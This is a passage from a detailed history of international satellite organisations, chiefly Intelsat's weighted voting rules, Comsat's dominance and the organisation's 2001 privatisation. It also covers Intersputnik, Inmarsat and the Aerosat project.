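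Fourteen kinds of decision required more support, including those on the type of satellite, the budget, the charge for using the system, large contracts, launches and the terms for new members. To pass one, supporters needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. Comsat had 61.0, so the threshold was 73.5. The other 18 signatories had only 39 votes in total, so they could pass none of these decisions without Comsat. But Comsat also needed 12.5 votes from them. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so Comsat needed at least 4 from the Europeans, who held the rest.

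The Europeans, with 30.5 votes, could therefore block a decision, but only if almost all of them voted together. If Britain, France or West Germany joined the three non-European members in supporting Comsat, Comsat had enough votes to pass a decision. No single ally gave it enough, though, and even Britain and Canada together fell short with 12.15 votes.

The Americans did not want this veto to delay the first satellites. If the committee had not decided within 60 days, the margin for some decisions fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5, which Canada, Australia and Japan could supply without European help. The lower margin applied to the type of satellite for the first global system, and to budgets, contracts and launches for that system and the experimental satellite before it. It did not apply to later improvements, or to other matters such as charges and the terms for new members. The Europeans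 could delay each decision on building the first system by 60 days, but could not block it if the other three sided with Comsat.

Europe lost its guaranteed veto as more countries joined. The margins stayed at 12.5 and 8.5, but new members brought votes that were neither American nor European. Once these members had about 4.4% of the total vote, they could combine with Canada, Australia and Japan to give Comsat the 12.5 votes it needed without European support. Comsat still had to persuade nearly every non-European member on the committee. Forethought's observation that important decisions required some European votes is therefore true of the founding members, but not of the whole interim period.

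According to Forethought, the committee made most decisions unanimously. But members knew how a vote would turn out, and that probably affected what they were willing to accept.

### Early Bird and global coverage

Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, went into geostationary orbit over the Atlantic in April 1965 and began commercial service in June. ComSat (1965) put its capacity at 240 circuits, almost half of the 550 overseas telephone circuits that AT&T had counted worldwide four years earlier.

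Membership grew quickly. The 34 countries that followed the first signatories included India, Indonesia, Egypt, Algeria and Ethiopia, and by the end of 1965 Nigeria, Pakistan, Venezuela and Yemen had joined. Lenkurt Demodulator (1966), an engineering newsletter, reported 54 members in December 1966. The growth relieved Carter, who said that the American delegation had insisted on open membership on behalf of countries absent from the negotiations, while the European telephone services would have been content with an organisation limited to the North Atlantic. He had also worried that Moscow would offer developing countries a subsidised alternative before they joined.

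A country that joined Intelsat also needed an earth station to get service. *Lenkurt Demodulator* forecast that at least 25 countries would have one in operation by 1971. The United States had opened the system to poor countries, and in 1966 the White House began a campaign to speed up construction of earth stations in selected developing countries. Its *National Security Action Memoranda* record that it wanted these countries to build the stations from their own resources, and that the President ruled out any special American fund.

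The 1964 agreement set a target of basic global coverage in the latter part of 1967. Intelsat reached it in 1969, about two years late but in time to broadcast the Moon landing that July. This was still only five years after the agreements were signed, and no other organisation had a comparable system.

Intelsat's charges fell over the following decades. Carter said in 1985 that they were 5% of what they had been in 1965, though he was working for Intelsat by then. Much of the fall came after the interim period, as satellites became larger and traffic grew. Comsat could not set the charges on its own, because setting them was one of the decisions that required 12.5 votes from other members.

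### Contracts and Comsat's double role

European governments had joined partly to build up their own industries, but their companies received little of the work. Comsat also preferred to do research itself, and other members had to press it to give more to outside contractors. According to Carter, American companies had won about $4.2 billion (91%) of the $4.6 billion in contracts that Intelsat had awarded by 1985. He cited the figure to show that the United States had not given its technology away. A European government could see it as evidence that the preference for comparable bids from member countries had made little difference in 20 years.

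The official answer was that Intelsat existed to provide good service cheaply, and that buying from less experienced firms would have made every member pay more. This was a reasonable defence of any single contract, but it did not address the Europeans' longer-term complaint that their firms could not become competitive without contracts. The restriction on using Intelsat's inventions elsewhere added to the problem.

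The second complaint was that Comsat was the largest owner and voted for the United States, but was also the manager whose work the committee was supposed to supervise. At the start, it cast 61% of the votes on the contractors it recommended. It also had shareholders to satisfy. *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and Intelsat* (Shifflet, 1985) argues that Washington intended Comsat to run the global system indefinitely and expected to keep its monopoly of the technology. The 12.5-vote rule was the main check, since it covered large contracts and Comsat's fee as manager. But Comsat prepared the designs, budgets and evaluations on which the other members had to vote.

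Some Europeans suspected that Washington was offering cooperation on other space projects to secure a monopoly in communications satellites. Huigens and von Merkatz made this charge in a 1966 report on ELDO, the European organisation for developing rockets. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1966) instructed American embassies to reply that the United States had consistently helped ELDO. The suspicion had some basis, because the White House was worried that American firms would help foreign countries build competing systems. President Johnson had approved a policy on such assistance in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965).

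In its October 1967 paper, the United States argued that members should judge Intelsat mainly by the quality and cost of its service, and that by this standard the single global system had succeeded. It conceded that some smaller members had no representative on the committee, and it proposed an annual assembly of all members. During the original negotiations, the Europeans had asked for a yearly meeting at which every country could speak as an equal, but Welch had refused. Carter came to think that such a meeting would have let members air their grievances before the renegotiation.

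## Intelsat from the definitive agreements to privatisation

The conference on Intelsat's permanent form opened in Washington in February 1969, when the organisation had 69 members. Leonard Marks, whom President Johnson had chosen to lead the American delegation, expected to finish in a single meeting, but the talks lasted 27 months and had three American chairmen. The last, Abbott Washburn, said in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States" for six years. The other members wanted to know how much control the United States would give up.

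### The disputes of 1969 to 1971

Comsat hoped to stay on as manager, but most other delegations wanted an international staff to take over quickly. Washburn credited Comsat's executives with recognising that an organisation with so many members could not remain under American control. Comsat's negotiator, John Johnson, still fought hard on each point, and delegates could spend weeks on a single rule.

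The members also disagreed about voting. The United States had proposed a modest assembly in which small members could take part. J. D. O'Connell, who directed the White House's telecommunications office, compared it to a large corporation's shareholders' meeting. In the Office of Telecommunications Management's *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), he advised against encouraging governments to attend. He warned that if votes in the assembly did not depend on use of the satellites, it might make decisions that hurt the largest users, above all the United States.

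Negotiators spent more weeks on regional systems. The United States wanted a single global system. O'Malley (1968) reported in a staff memorandum, *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968*, that the Europeans wanted the right to set up a separate system for one country or for a compact group of countries with economic or cultural ties. The owners would consult Intelsat about technical and economic compatibility but would not need its approval. Comsat's Johnson recommended accepting this, but O'Malley and O'Connell opposed it. O'Connell expected heavy users to design satellites for their own traffic and to carry smaller countries' calls only when it suited them. France wanted to go further and reduce Intelsat to a loose confederation of three regional systems. O'Malley thought France hoped to dominate the one for Europe and Africa.

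Under the interim rules, Comsat had often needed the votes of Japan and Australia against the Europeans. Washburn recalled that in May 1970 their delegations put together a package of solutions that the conference adopted. A "mini-package" in the spring of 1971 settled most of the remaining issues. Comsat would manage the satellites for six more years, governments would have equal votes in an assembly, and members could set up regional systems after consulting Intelsat. The term on regional systems was close to the European proposal that O'Connell had wanted to reject.

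Governments began signing the definitive agreements on 20 August 1971. To take effect, the agreements needed acceptance by two-thirds of the interim members, together holding two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than a third of the quotas, so it could block any replacement of the interim arrangements. The agreements took effect on 12 February 1973, eight days before the 18-month time limit expired.

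### Four organs and their voting rules

The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971) gave Intelsat four organs. As before, each party was a state, and each signatory was the body that invested in the satellites.

| Organ | Who belonged | Votes on matters of substance | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties, every two years | All member states | One each; two-thirds of those voting | Amendments, advice on general policy, findings on separate systems |
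| Meeting of Signatories, every year | All signatories | One each; two-thirds of those voting | General rules on charges, capacity and earth stations; the limit on capital |
| Board of Governors, at least four times a year | About 20 governors for the larger investors, and up to five for regional groups | Weighted by investment, with an alternative by number of governors | Satellites, contracts, budgets and rates |
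| Executive organ | Permanent staff | None | Administration at first, and later all management |

The treaty called the Assembly the principal organ, but on general policy the Assembly could only give views and recommendations. The Board ran the business. A signatory with a small share could join others to reach the minimum share for a Board seat. Five or more signatories from one ITU region could also claim a seat whatever their combined share, up to two such seats per region. Washburn thought the developing countries ended up satisfied with their representation.

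Under the *Operating Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), each signatory's investment share now equalled its percentage of all signatories' use of the satellites, measured by charges over the previous six months. Intelsat recalculated the shares every March. The minimum share was 0.05%. A signatory could ask for a smaller share than its use implied if others would take up the difference.

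When shares changed, signatories whose shares had risen paid those whose shares had fallen. The price was book value, roughly the original cost of the assets minus depreciation and debts. If the net assets were worth $400 million, a signatory whose share rose from 2% to 3% paid $4 million. This system replaced the forecast-based quotas of 1964.

The new rule also removed much of the conflict over charges. Previously, heavy users with small quotas had paid for other members' returns. Under the new rule, a signatory that accounted for 5% of use owned about 5% of Intelsat. If the Board raised total charges by $10 million, that signatory would pay $500,000 more as a customer and be due about the same amount as an owner.

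### The 40% limit

Comsat's share of the capital was still about 52% in 1972. Under the new rules, no governor could cast more than 40% of the Board's votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally. The Board was supposed to seek unanimity. If it failed, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the weighted votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their voting weight.

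Suppose Comsat was entitled to 52% of the votes on a Board of 21. Its share fell by 12 percentage points to 40%, and each of the other 20 governors gained 0.6 points. A governor with 1% therefore rose to 1.6%, a much larger proportional gain than for one with 7%. Passing a decision required two-thirds of the votes, so Comsat needed the support of governors holding another 26.7%.

Comsat could block a decision more easily. The other 20 governors together held 60% of the vote, less than the two-thirds they needed to win a weighted vote against Comsat. But any 18 of them could pass a decision under the alternative rule, which ignored the weights. To prevent this, Comsat needed three allies, who could be the three smallest investors on the Board. Comsat had lost the veto it held alone under the interim agreements, but it was still very hard to outvote.

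The 40% limit did not apply to ownership or to the ratification of treaty amendments. Once the Assembly had approved an amendment, two-thirds of the member states had to accept it, and they had to represent two-thirds of all investment, with the American share counted in full. Alternatively, 85% of the states could accept it, regardless of investment. With 79 members, the number Washburn gave for the end of the talks, the United States would have needed 11 other states to join it in blocking this second route.

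Some investment in Intelsat carried no votes on its Board. Votes depended only on international traffic and on domestic traffic that crossed the high seas, foreign territory or exceptional natural barriers. A country that leased capacity for ordinary domestic television therefore acquired a larger share of Intelsat without gaining voting power.

### The handover from Comsat

Intelsat became a legal person and took over the satellites from the signatories. A Secretary General handled administration and was its legal representative. Comsat kept the technical and operational work under a contract that ran until February 1979, and for the first few years it answered directly to the Board. The Secretary General could observe Comsat's major contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise Comsat.

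The members set deadlines to ensure that this arrangement ended. The Board had to commission reports from at least three management consultants and recommend a permanent structure within four years, and the Assembly had to adopt one within five. A Director General was to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat for the rest of its contract.

Washburn remembered a promise that Intelsat would afterwards contract work out to Comsat as far as practicable, but the treaty contained no such promise. The Director General was to contract out technical work to "one or more competent entities", which could be of various nationalities or belong to Intelsat itself.

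The Europeans also gained on contracts and inventions. Intelsat had to invite bids internationally and accept the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. If bids were equally good, it had to choose in a way that encouraged worldwide competition. Contractors kept their inventions, but Intelsat normally had to secure the right for firms in member countries to use them, free of charge in Intelsat's system and on fair and reasonable terms for any other purpose. A German company, for example, could now seek a licence to use Intelsat's technology in a German satellite.

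### Article XIV and Symphonie

Article XIV covered separate systems. The procedure depended on the kind of service:

- For domestic telephone and television, a member consulted the Board, which considered only technical compatibility, including the use of frequencies and orbits.
- For international public services, a member consulted the Assembly through the Board. The Assembly also had to consider whether the system would do Intelsat "significant economic harm" or hinder direct links through its satellites.
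- For specialised services such as navigation or weather observation, the Assembly considered only technical compatibility.

Systems built solely for national security were exempt. For all others, Intelsat had six months to respond and could only make a recommendation. The United States had wanted binding decisions, and the negotiators argued at length over sanctions before leaving them out. A member could legally go ahead after an unfavourable finding, so the rule on economic harm was weaker than a veto, although Katkin (2001), in *"Open Access" to Monopoly Cable Platforms Versus "Direct Access"*, calls it a veto that Intelsat never used.

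The United States was still the only member that could put a communications satellite into geostationary orbit, and its power to refuse launches supplied the missing sanction. O'Connell had written in 1968 that launches were the one area in which the United States could protect its commitments to Intelsat, and he wanted it to refuse to launch any satellite whose use conflicted with Intelsat's objectives.

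The test case was Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites that France and West Germany were developing together. In October 1968, NASA offered to launch them for a fee if the governments could agree that they were experimental. Any later operational use would have to follow Intelsat's rules. A French foreign ministry official thought the reply was favourable but regretted that NASA's definition of an experiment seemed to exclude regular government traffic. The French had talked about using Symphonie for telephone calls, television and data within Europe and to Africa, the Near East, South America and Quebec. The project's directors interpreted NASA's reply as a refusal to launch an operational system and decided to use a European rocket instead.

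Launches soon became part of another negotiation, over NASA's invitation to Europe to help develop the Space Shuttle and other projects to follow the Apollo Moon flights. The United States wanted Europe to pay at least 10% of the Shuttle's development cost, then estimated at $10 billion over ten years. European governments could not afford both this and a rocket of their own, so they asked for guaranteed American launches. In October 1970, Under Secretary of State U. Alexis Johnson offered to launch any European satellite on which Intelsat had made no negative finding, even if the United States had voted against it.

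The offer left open what would happen if neither side won the support of two-thirds of the Assembly. Comsat's president complained about it, and in January 1971 Under Secretary Johnson sent him a narrower reading. He wrote in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* that a regional system's backers would have to persuade two-thirds of the Assembly that the system would do no significant economic harm, and that failure to do so would count as a negative finding.

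If all 79 members voted, Europe would have needed 27 votes to prevent a negative finding under the first reading, but 53 to win approval under the second. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" of a two-thirds vote in favour of a system that the United States opposed. In a covering memorandum, he said he had used wording passed to his office the day before, which suggests that Comsat had helped to draft the reassurance it received.

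In September 1971, Washington dropped the link with the Shuttle but kept the two-thirds condition. For launches, it therefore treated a vote that the new treaty made advisory as binding. The two sides then argued about which region a European satellite could serve. Europe wanted to cover the ITU's European Broadcasting Area, which extended to North Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. In June 1972, Johnson refused to support a definition that wide.

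Europa II, the rocket intended for Symphonie, failed in November 1971, and the Europeans cancelled it in April 1973. That July, European ministers approved a new rocket, later named Ariane. France and West Germany had to return to NASA to launch Symphonie, and in June 1974 they accepted that the system would remain experimental unless Intelsat's procedures allowed broader use. NASA launched the satellites from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* reports that the contract ruled out commercial use.

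Hubert Curien, a former head of the French space agency, said in Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* that Symphonie helped bring about the decision to build Ariane. The launch terms from 1968 to 1972 could have caused that decision, but the final Symphonie agreement cannot have, because ministers had approved the rocket almost a year earlier.

The American terms were only part of the reason Europe built Ariane. France had wanted an independent launcher since the early 1960s, while Britain preferred to buy American launches and West Germany put much of its money into a laboratory for the Shuttle. The terms strengthened the French case by making it uncertain whether Europe could ever launch a commercial satellite. Ariane later won most of the world's commercial launches, and the United States lost its means of enforcing Article XIV.

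### One price for every route

Under Article V of the treaty, Intelsat had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of use. A circuit between two small countries cost as much as one between New York and London.

Under a uniform price, busy routes could subsidise quieter ones. Suppose Intelsat operates two satellites, each costing $20 million a year. Customers use 2,000 circuits on the first, over the Atlantic, and 500 on the second, over an ocean with less traffic. Each circuit costs $10,000 on the first and $40,000 on the second. A uniform price that covers both satellites is $16,000 a circuit. The Atlantic customers then pay $12 million more than their satellite costs, which covers the shortfall on the second.

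A rival that serves only the Atlantic can undercut Intelsat's price of $16,000 and still make a profit. If it takes half the Atlantic traffic, Intelsat still has to recover $40 million in costs, but from only 1,500 circuits, so its price rises to about $26,700 per circuit. That gives more Atlantic customers reason to leave. Article XIV's test of significant economic harm was meant to guard against this kind of loss.

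Uniform pricing did not always involve a subsidy, however. Distance made little difference to the cost of a circuit on a single satellite, so an equal price per circuit was close to the actual cost. The subsidies were between satellites with different amounts of traffic, and from busy routes on which a cable would have been cheaper. They also applied only to the satellite service. A poor country still had to pay for its own earth station, and its telephone company could charge callers whatever the government allowed.

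### Domestic, regional and private rivals

Canada put its first domestic communications satellite into orbit in 1972, and Indonesia followed in 1976. Such systems took little of Intelsat's main business, since most domestic traffic had never gone through it. Intelsat also leased spare capacity to countries that did not want their own satellite. Regional organisations were a closer substitute, because they carried traffic between members. Western European telephone administrations set up Eutelsat in 1977, and the Arab states' system, Arabsat, launched its first satellite in 1985. The members of both organisations stayed in Intelsat.

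Intelsat's membership nevertheless kept growing. The government in Taiwan withdrew in 1976, and the People's Republic of China joined the following year. By 1985 it had 110 members, and Washburn noted that the Soviet Union used the satellites without being a member.

The challenge to the single system for intercontinental traffic came from the United States. According to Katkin, the FCC protected Comsat from competing satellites until the mid-1980s, and American carriers had to buy access to Intelsat through Comsat. By the time of *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, a law review note on Article XIV, five companies had applied to offer intercontinental satellite services. In November 1984 President Reagan determined that the national interest required such systems, which was the Communications Satellite Act's condition for allowing them. The FCC approved the first applications in 1985.

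The US government tried to limit the damage to Intelsat. The new companies could sell private networks and television links, but they could not connect to the public telephone network, which provided most of Intelsat's revenue. They also had to go through the Article XIV consultation. Washburn pointed out that the United States could proceed even if the other members objected, though it would be "thumbing its nose" at them. It would face no sanctions for doing so, although it had argued for sanctions in 1970.

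PanAmSat, founded by the Spanish-language television executive Rene Anselmo, became the first private company to operate an international satellite system. An Ariane rocket launched its first satellite in June 1988. The company had no other satellite until 1994, so it was a small competitor for several years. PanAmSat's importance was partly political, because it showed that a private company could provide intercontinental service and it lobbied against Intelsat's legal privileges, which included exemption from tax.

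Fibre-optic cables did more direct harm to the telephone business. TAT-8, the first to cross the Atlantic, opened in December 1988 and could carry about 40,000 calls at once. Cable calls also avoided the delay of a geostationary link. Cables were best suited to busy routes between rich countries, where uniform pricing had left satellite circuits expensive relative to their cost.

Article XIV applied only to satellites, so it did not protect Intelsat from competition by cables, which were often built by Intelsat's own signatories. When a national telephone company moved its calls to a cable, its share of Intelsat fell at the next calculation, and it got part of its investment back at book value. This rule, which matched ownership to use, made it easy for the biggest customers to leave.

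Satellites kept their advantage in broadcasting to many places at once, a use that attracted PanAmSat and other private companies. They also kept their advantage in reaching countries without a cable, the use that had depended most on revenue from busy routes.

### Privatisation in 2001

By the 1990s, Intelsat's competitors complained that it was immune from lawsuits, exempt from taxes and closely tied to the national telephone companies that decided which satellites to use. Intelsat's members began to restructure it in 1998 by transferring several satellites to a new Dutch company, New Skies. In the United States, the FCC ruled in 1999 that carriers and other users could buy capacity from Intelsat at wholesale rates without going through Comsat.

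Congress then passed the Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications (ORBIT) Act, which became law on 17 March 2000 and set conditions for a competitive privatisation. Intelsat's successor had to give up its privileges and immunities, become independent of the old signatories and offer shares to the public. If it did not comply, the FCC could restrict its access to the American market. The United States could not privatise a treaty organisation by statute, but few owners would have wanted Intelsat to lose access to its largest market.

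The ORBIT Act also wrote the FCC's ruling on direct access into law. As Katkin observes, this provision applied only to the treaty organisation, so it ceased to matter 16 months later, when that organisation no longer had any satellites. Congress removed the old limits on ownership of Comsat, and the defence company Lockheed Martin completed its purchase of Comsat that August.

On 18 July 2001, Intelsat transferred its satellites and business to a group of private companies, and the signatories received shares in place of their investments. A subsidiary in Delaware held the American licences for existing and planned satellites in the main frequency bands.

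Intelsat's orbital rights had to be handled separately, because only governments can make filings with the ITU, and under the Outer Space Treaty neither Intelsat nor its members had ever owned the positions. The United States and Britain took over the filings that Intelsat's members had held in common and licensed the privatised company to use them. The company kept its orbital positions and their international protection on condition that it met certain public obligations.

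### ITSO and the purchase by SES

The member states remained in a small intergovernmental body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), which owns no satellites. Its task was to ensure that the company followed three core principles: maintaining global coverage and connectivity, serving customers who depended on it for lifeline connections, and giving access without discrimination. Lifeline contracts guaranteed capacity at protected prices to poor countries and others with few alternatives. A public services agreement between ITSO and the company made these duties enforceable.

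Poor countries had previously benefited from a system-wide price rule and a place on the body that set the rates. They now depended on contracts with a private company and on a supervisor with far fewer powers. ITSO's strongest threat concerns the frequency assignments in the former common filings, which it calls the Parties' Common Heritage. According to ITSO (2026), since January 2017 these assignments may go to another operator that has signed a public services agreement if the company gives them up, misuses them or loses access to them. Such a transfer would be difficult because the new operator would need suitable satellites and the cooperation of the government holding the filing.

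The company changed hands several times. Private-equity firms bought it in 2005, before it had offered shares to the public. It merged with its former rival PanAmSat in 2006 and was in bankruptcy proceedings from 2020 to 2022. On 30 April 2024 the Luxembourg operator SES announced that it would buy the company Intelsat. ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre la adquisición de Intelsat por SES* (2026) calls this an event of unprecedented importance for ITSO's future.

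Communications Daily's *SES/Intelsat Deal Sees Suggestions of C-Band Conditions* (2024) put the price at $3.1 billion and reported that the FCC was waiting for a security review of foreign ownership. The FCC approved the deal on 11 July 2025 and informed ITSO (*FCC Approval Granted for SES Acquisition of Intelsat*, 2025). SES completed the purchase six days later. It had already bought New Skies in 2006, so it now owns both businesses that came out of the treaty organisation.

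ITSO has 149 member states, more than Intelsat had when it was privatised. ITSO (2026) now describes its mission as ensuring that SES meets the public service obligations. It has been considering changes to the agreement it originally made with the company Intelsat, according to its *Informe de la Directora General sobre las posibles revisiones* (2026). The director general prepared the possible changes and ITSO's 2026–2028 strategic plan for an Assembly of Parties scheduled for 30 September to 2 October 2026.

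### Why the treaty organisation ended

Competition is the best-supported explanation, but it came from both fibre cables and private satellite companies. Fibre cables would have taken telephone traffic from busy routes whatever governments decided about satellites. Private satellite companies could challenge Intelsat only because the United States licensed them. It approved the first applications about three years before the first transatlantic fibre cable opened. The United States also used access to its own market to press for privatisation. A different American policy might have preserved a smaller treaty organisation that concentrated on television and remote countries, though its members would have had to find another way to pay for routes with little traffic.

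The end of the Cold War fits the dates less well, because Reagan made his decision in 1984, when relations with the Soviet Union were poor. But the Cold War had once been a reason to defend the single system. In 1968 O'Connell feared that a looser policy on regional satellites would help the Soviet Union attract countries to its own system, Intersputnik. By 2000 that danger had gone, and Congress could put pressure on Intelsat with little diplomatic harm. The change probably made privatisation easier rather than starting it.

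Critics also blamed Intelsat's own inefficiency, and its structure gave them some grounds. Governors from more than 20 signatories or groups had to agree on major decisions, and the Board set charges to recover costs and a return on capital, which gave Intelsat little incentive to cut costs. The Board could create new types of service with their own rates, but it could not lower the price of an existing service on one route to match a competitor.

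Intelsat's record before it faced competition is harder to criticise. Charges had fallen steeply since 1965, membership had grown, and Washburn said in 1985 that no member had asked to amend the agreements. Comsat, the intermediary between Intelsat and its American customers until 1999, was also responsible for some of the high prices Americans paid. Slow decisions and uniform rates did Intelsat little harm while customers had no alternative, but became serious weaknesses once competitors appeared.

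## Intersputnik, Inmarsat and Aerosat

Governments planned three other joint satellite systems in the 1970s. Intersputnik linked the Soviet Union with its allies. Inmarsat served ships, and both the United States and the Soviet Union were members. Aerosat, an American, European and Canadian project for aircraft over the Atlantic, never launched a satellite.

### Intersputnik

The Soviet Union had no communications satellite when its officials discussed Intelsat with the Americans in 1964, according to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*. The Soviets launched their first, Molniya, in April 1965.

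According to the CIA, the main Soviet objection to Intelsat was its voting system. If the Soviet Union had joined in 1964, it would have had 0.5% of the votes, too little for a seat of its own on a committee where the United States held a majority. Soviet officials also thought the goal of a single global system was hostile to Molniya, and they objected to the requirement that members belong to the ITU, which kept out East Germany.

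The Soviet Union and its allies signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the "Intersputnik" International System* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1973) in Moscow in November 1971, three months after governments began signing Intelsat's definitive agreements. Nine states ratified it in 1972: the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Hungary, Mongolia, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Romania, Poland and Cuba.

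Each member had one vote on Intersputnik's Board. If the members could not agree unanimously, two-thirds of them could make a decision, so six of the nine could outvote the Soviet Union. But a decision did not bind a member that had declined to support it and submitted written reservations. Members contributed capital in proportion to their use of the system, and only those that consented to an expansion had to pay for it.

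The Soviet Union gave up little control by accepting equal votes, because the other members depended on its satellites and rockets. It lent Intersputnik channels free of charge until the end of 1973, and after that the organisation was to lease them. If the other eight members had voted for a lease price that the Soviet Union disliked, it could have entered a reservation and refused to lease the channels.

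Intersputnik stayed small partly because Intelsat had started seven years earlier and already had 79 members. A country that wanted telephone links with Western Europe, Japan or the United States needed Intelsat, and joining Intersputnik as well meant paying for another earth station. Until Intersputnik began using geostationary satellites in 1978, that station also needed tracking antennas.

The treaty required the Board to set charges at the average world level, so it did not offer developing countries the lasting subsidy that Carter had feared. A new member had to declare that it shared the organisation's goals and principles. The next states to join included Democratic Yemen in 1980 and Afghanistan and Laos in 1981, according to the United Nations Treaty Series (1986). All three had governments close to Moscow.

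After the Cold War, Intersputnik became a commercial business. In 1992 the FCC allowed AT&T to use it for calls between the United States and Russia. Intersputnik says its main activity is now leasing satellite capacity to broadcasters, telecommunications companies and corporate customers. It has about 25 member states. Germany left in 2023 and Poland in 2025, and the Czech Republic and Bulgaria have announced that they will leave.

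### How the superpowers came to share Inmarsat

In the early 1970s, ships far from land still depended on short-wave radio. Comsat developed an American maritime satellite system, Marisat. In 1973, according to the European Space Agency (ESA), Norway and eight other European countries backed an experimental maritime satellite, Marots. Meanwhile, the UN's shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO), convened a conference on a global maritime satellite system. The Soviet Union was already a member of the agency.

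The conference produced the *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1979), which opened for signature in London in September 1976. The convention met each of the Soviet objections to Intelsat. Any state could join, whether or not it belonged to the ITU. Members could build separate systems after consulting Inmarsat, whose recommendations did not bind them. They did not have to consult it about systems that already existed or served national security.

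The biggest change was in how shares were calculated. Investment and votes still depended on use, but the negotiators attributed half of each call to the country on land and half to the country whose flag the ship flew. A call from a Norwegian tanker to Tokyo counted equally for Norway and Japan. This gave weight to countries with large merchant fleets, including the Soviet Union. The table shows the initial shares listed in the annex to Inmarsat's operating agreement.

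| Signatories from | Initial share (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | 17.00 |
| United Kingdom | 12.00 |
| Soviet Union, including Byelorussia and Ukraine | 11.00 |
| Norway | 9.50 |
| Japan | 8.45 |
| Italy | 4.37 |
| France, West Germany, Greece and the Netherlands | 3.50 each |
| Canada | 3.20 |
| 29 other states | 21.93 |

The shares add up to 101.45%, so the agreement provided for scaling them down to 100%. It initially limited the members' total net investment and contractual commitments to $200 million, which capped a 17% share at $34 million.

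Liberia had a share of only 0.1%, although shipowners from many countries registered their vessels there. If a country's ships generated more than 20 times as much traffic as its territory, it could ask for a share based on twice the land traffic, with a minimum of 0.1%. Liberia therefore did not have to finance a system that mostly served foreign owners.

As in Intelsat, a government could name a public or private body to invest in Inmarsat for it, which suited different economic systems. The United States chose Comsat, and the Soviet Union chose a state enterprise.

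The convention could take effect only if states holding 95% of the initial shares joined within three years. At first this gave each of the five largest investors a veto, but after two years other members could take up larger shares to cover that of a state that had not joined. The United States joined in February 1979 and the Soviet Union in March. Canada's signature on 17 May met the 95% requirement, and the convention took effect 60 days later, seven weeks before the deadline. The states that had joined by 17 May accounted for only about 72 of the original 101.45 points, so some of them must have accepted larger shares than the table shows.

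### Voting and peaceful purposes

Like Intelsat, Inmarsat had an Assembly in which members had equal votes, and a smaller Council that ran the business. Eighteen of the Council's 22 members represented the largest investors or groups of investors. The Assembly elected the other four to balance representation among regions, taking developing countries into account.

A substantive decision in the Council needed a majority of the 22 representatives, and that majority had to hold at least two-thirds of the votes by investment. The US share in the table was far too small for a veto. Even the United States and the Soviet Union together had only about 28%, less than the third they needed to block a decision. The larger shares that some members accepted in 1979 would have changed these figures. A member could cast more than 25% of the votes only if it had offered its surplus shares to the other members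 and they had declined them.

Article 3 of the Inmarsat convention required the organization to "act exclusively for peaceful purposes", but the convention's list of definitions did not include the phrase. A strict reading would rule out any military use, whereas the United States has long interpreted "peaceful" in space law as ruling out only aggression. The difference began to matter in practice when navies installed Inmarsat terminals, and American and allied forces used the system in the Gulf War of 1991.

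Several provisions of the convention supported allowing military use. It opened the satellites to ships of all nations and defined a ship as a vessel of any type, with no exception for warships. Article 3 restricted what the organisation did and did not mention its customers. The Assembly had to keep Inmarsat's activities consistent with the UN Charter, which permits self-defence and force authorised by the Security Council. But if "peaceful" meant only "lawful under the Charter", the clause in Article 3 added nothing to the separate duty to respect the Charter. The strict reading gave the clause more effect, but it was harder to enforce on a system that carried private calls for thousands of ships.

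### The distress service and privatisation

Inmarsat began operating in 1982 with leased satellites. A crew in trouble could now call for help by satellite instead of relying on another ship being within radio range. COMSAT History describes a case in which a tanker's crew got advice by satellite from a hospital in San Francisco, and doctors later credited the advice with saving a man's leg. During the 1990s, the IMO phased in the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System, which lets a crew member press a button to send the ship's identity and position by satellite to a rescue centre.

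Inmarsat also extended its service to aircraft and then to users on land, but such changes were slow because, as in Intelsat, member states had to ratify amendments. Amendments the Assembly adopted in 1985 took effect in 1989, and those it adopted in 1989 took effect in 1997, according to i-law's *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)*.

By then private companies were preparing their own mobile satellite systems, and many members did not want to invest more in Inmarsat. The American government wanted a "pro-competitive restructuring" of both Inmarsat and Intelsat, according to the 1997 *Testimony of Acting Associate Administrator Gleason*. Other members wanted to keep public control over maritime safety. In April 1998 the Assembly agreed to separate the commercial business from the oversight of maritime safety. A British company took over the satellites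 and the business on 15 April 1999, two years before Intelsat's privatisation.

The treaty organisation continued as the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO). Its primary purpose, in the current text of its convention, is to ensure that each provider delivers satellite communications for the distress system under the IMO's rules (IMSO 2024). It no longer runs satellites but must still act only for peaceful purposes.

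IMSO has a narrower task than ITSO, the body that supervises Intelsat's successor, but depends less on one company. Iridium, which operates satellites in low Earth orbit, also provides the distress service, so if one provider failed, ships with suitable equipment could use another. If Intelsat's successor failed, ITSO would have to find a new operator for a whole set of public obligations.

### Aerosat

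Aircraft over the Atlantic had a similar communications problem. Ground radar reached only about 300 nautical miles, so pilots estimated their own positions and reported them over a few crowded short-wave channels. Controllers therefore kept aircraft flying at the same altitude 120 nautical miles apart sideways and 20 minutes apart along their route. Engineers expected satellites to reduce these gaps to 30 nautical miles and 5 minutes, according to *The Aeronautical Satellite System* (Sebesta, 1996), a history written for the European Space Agency.

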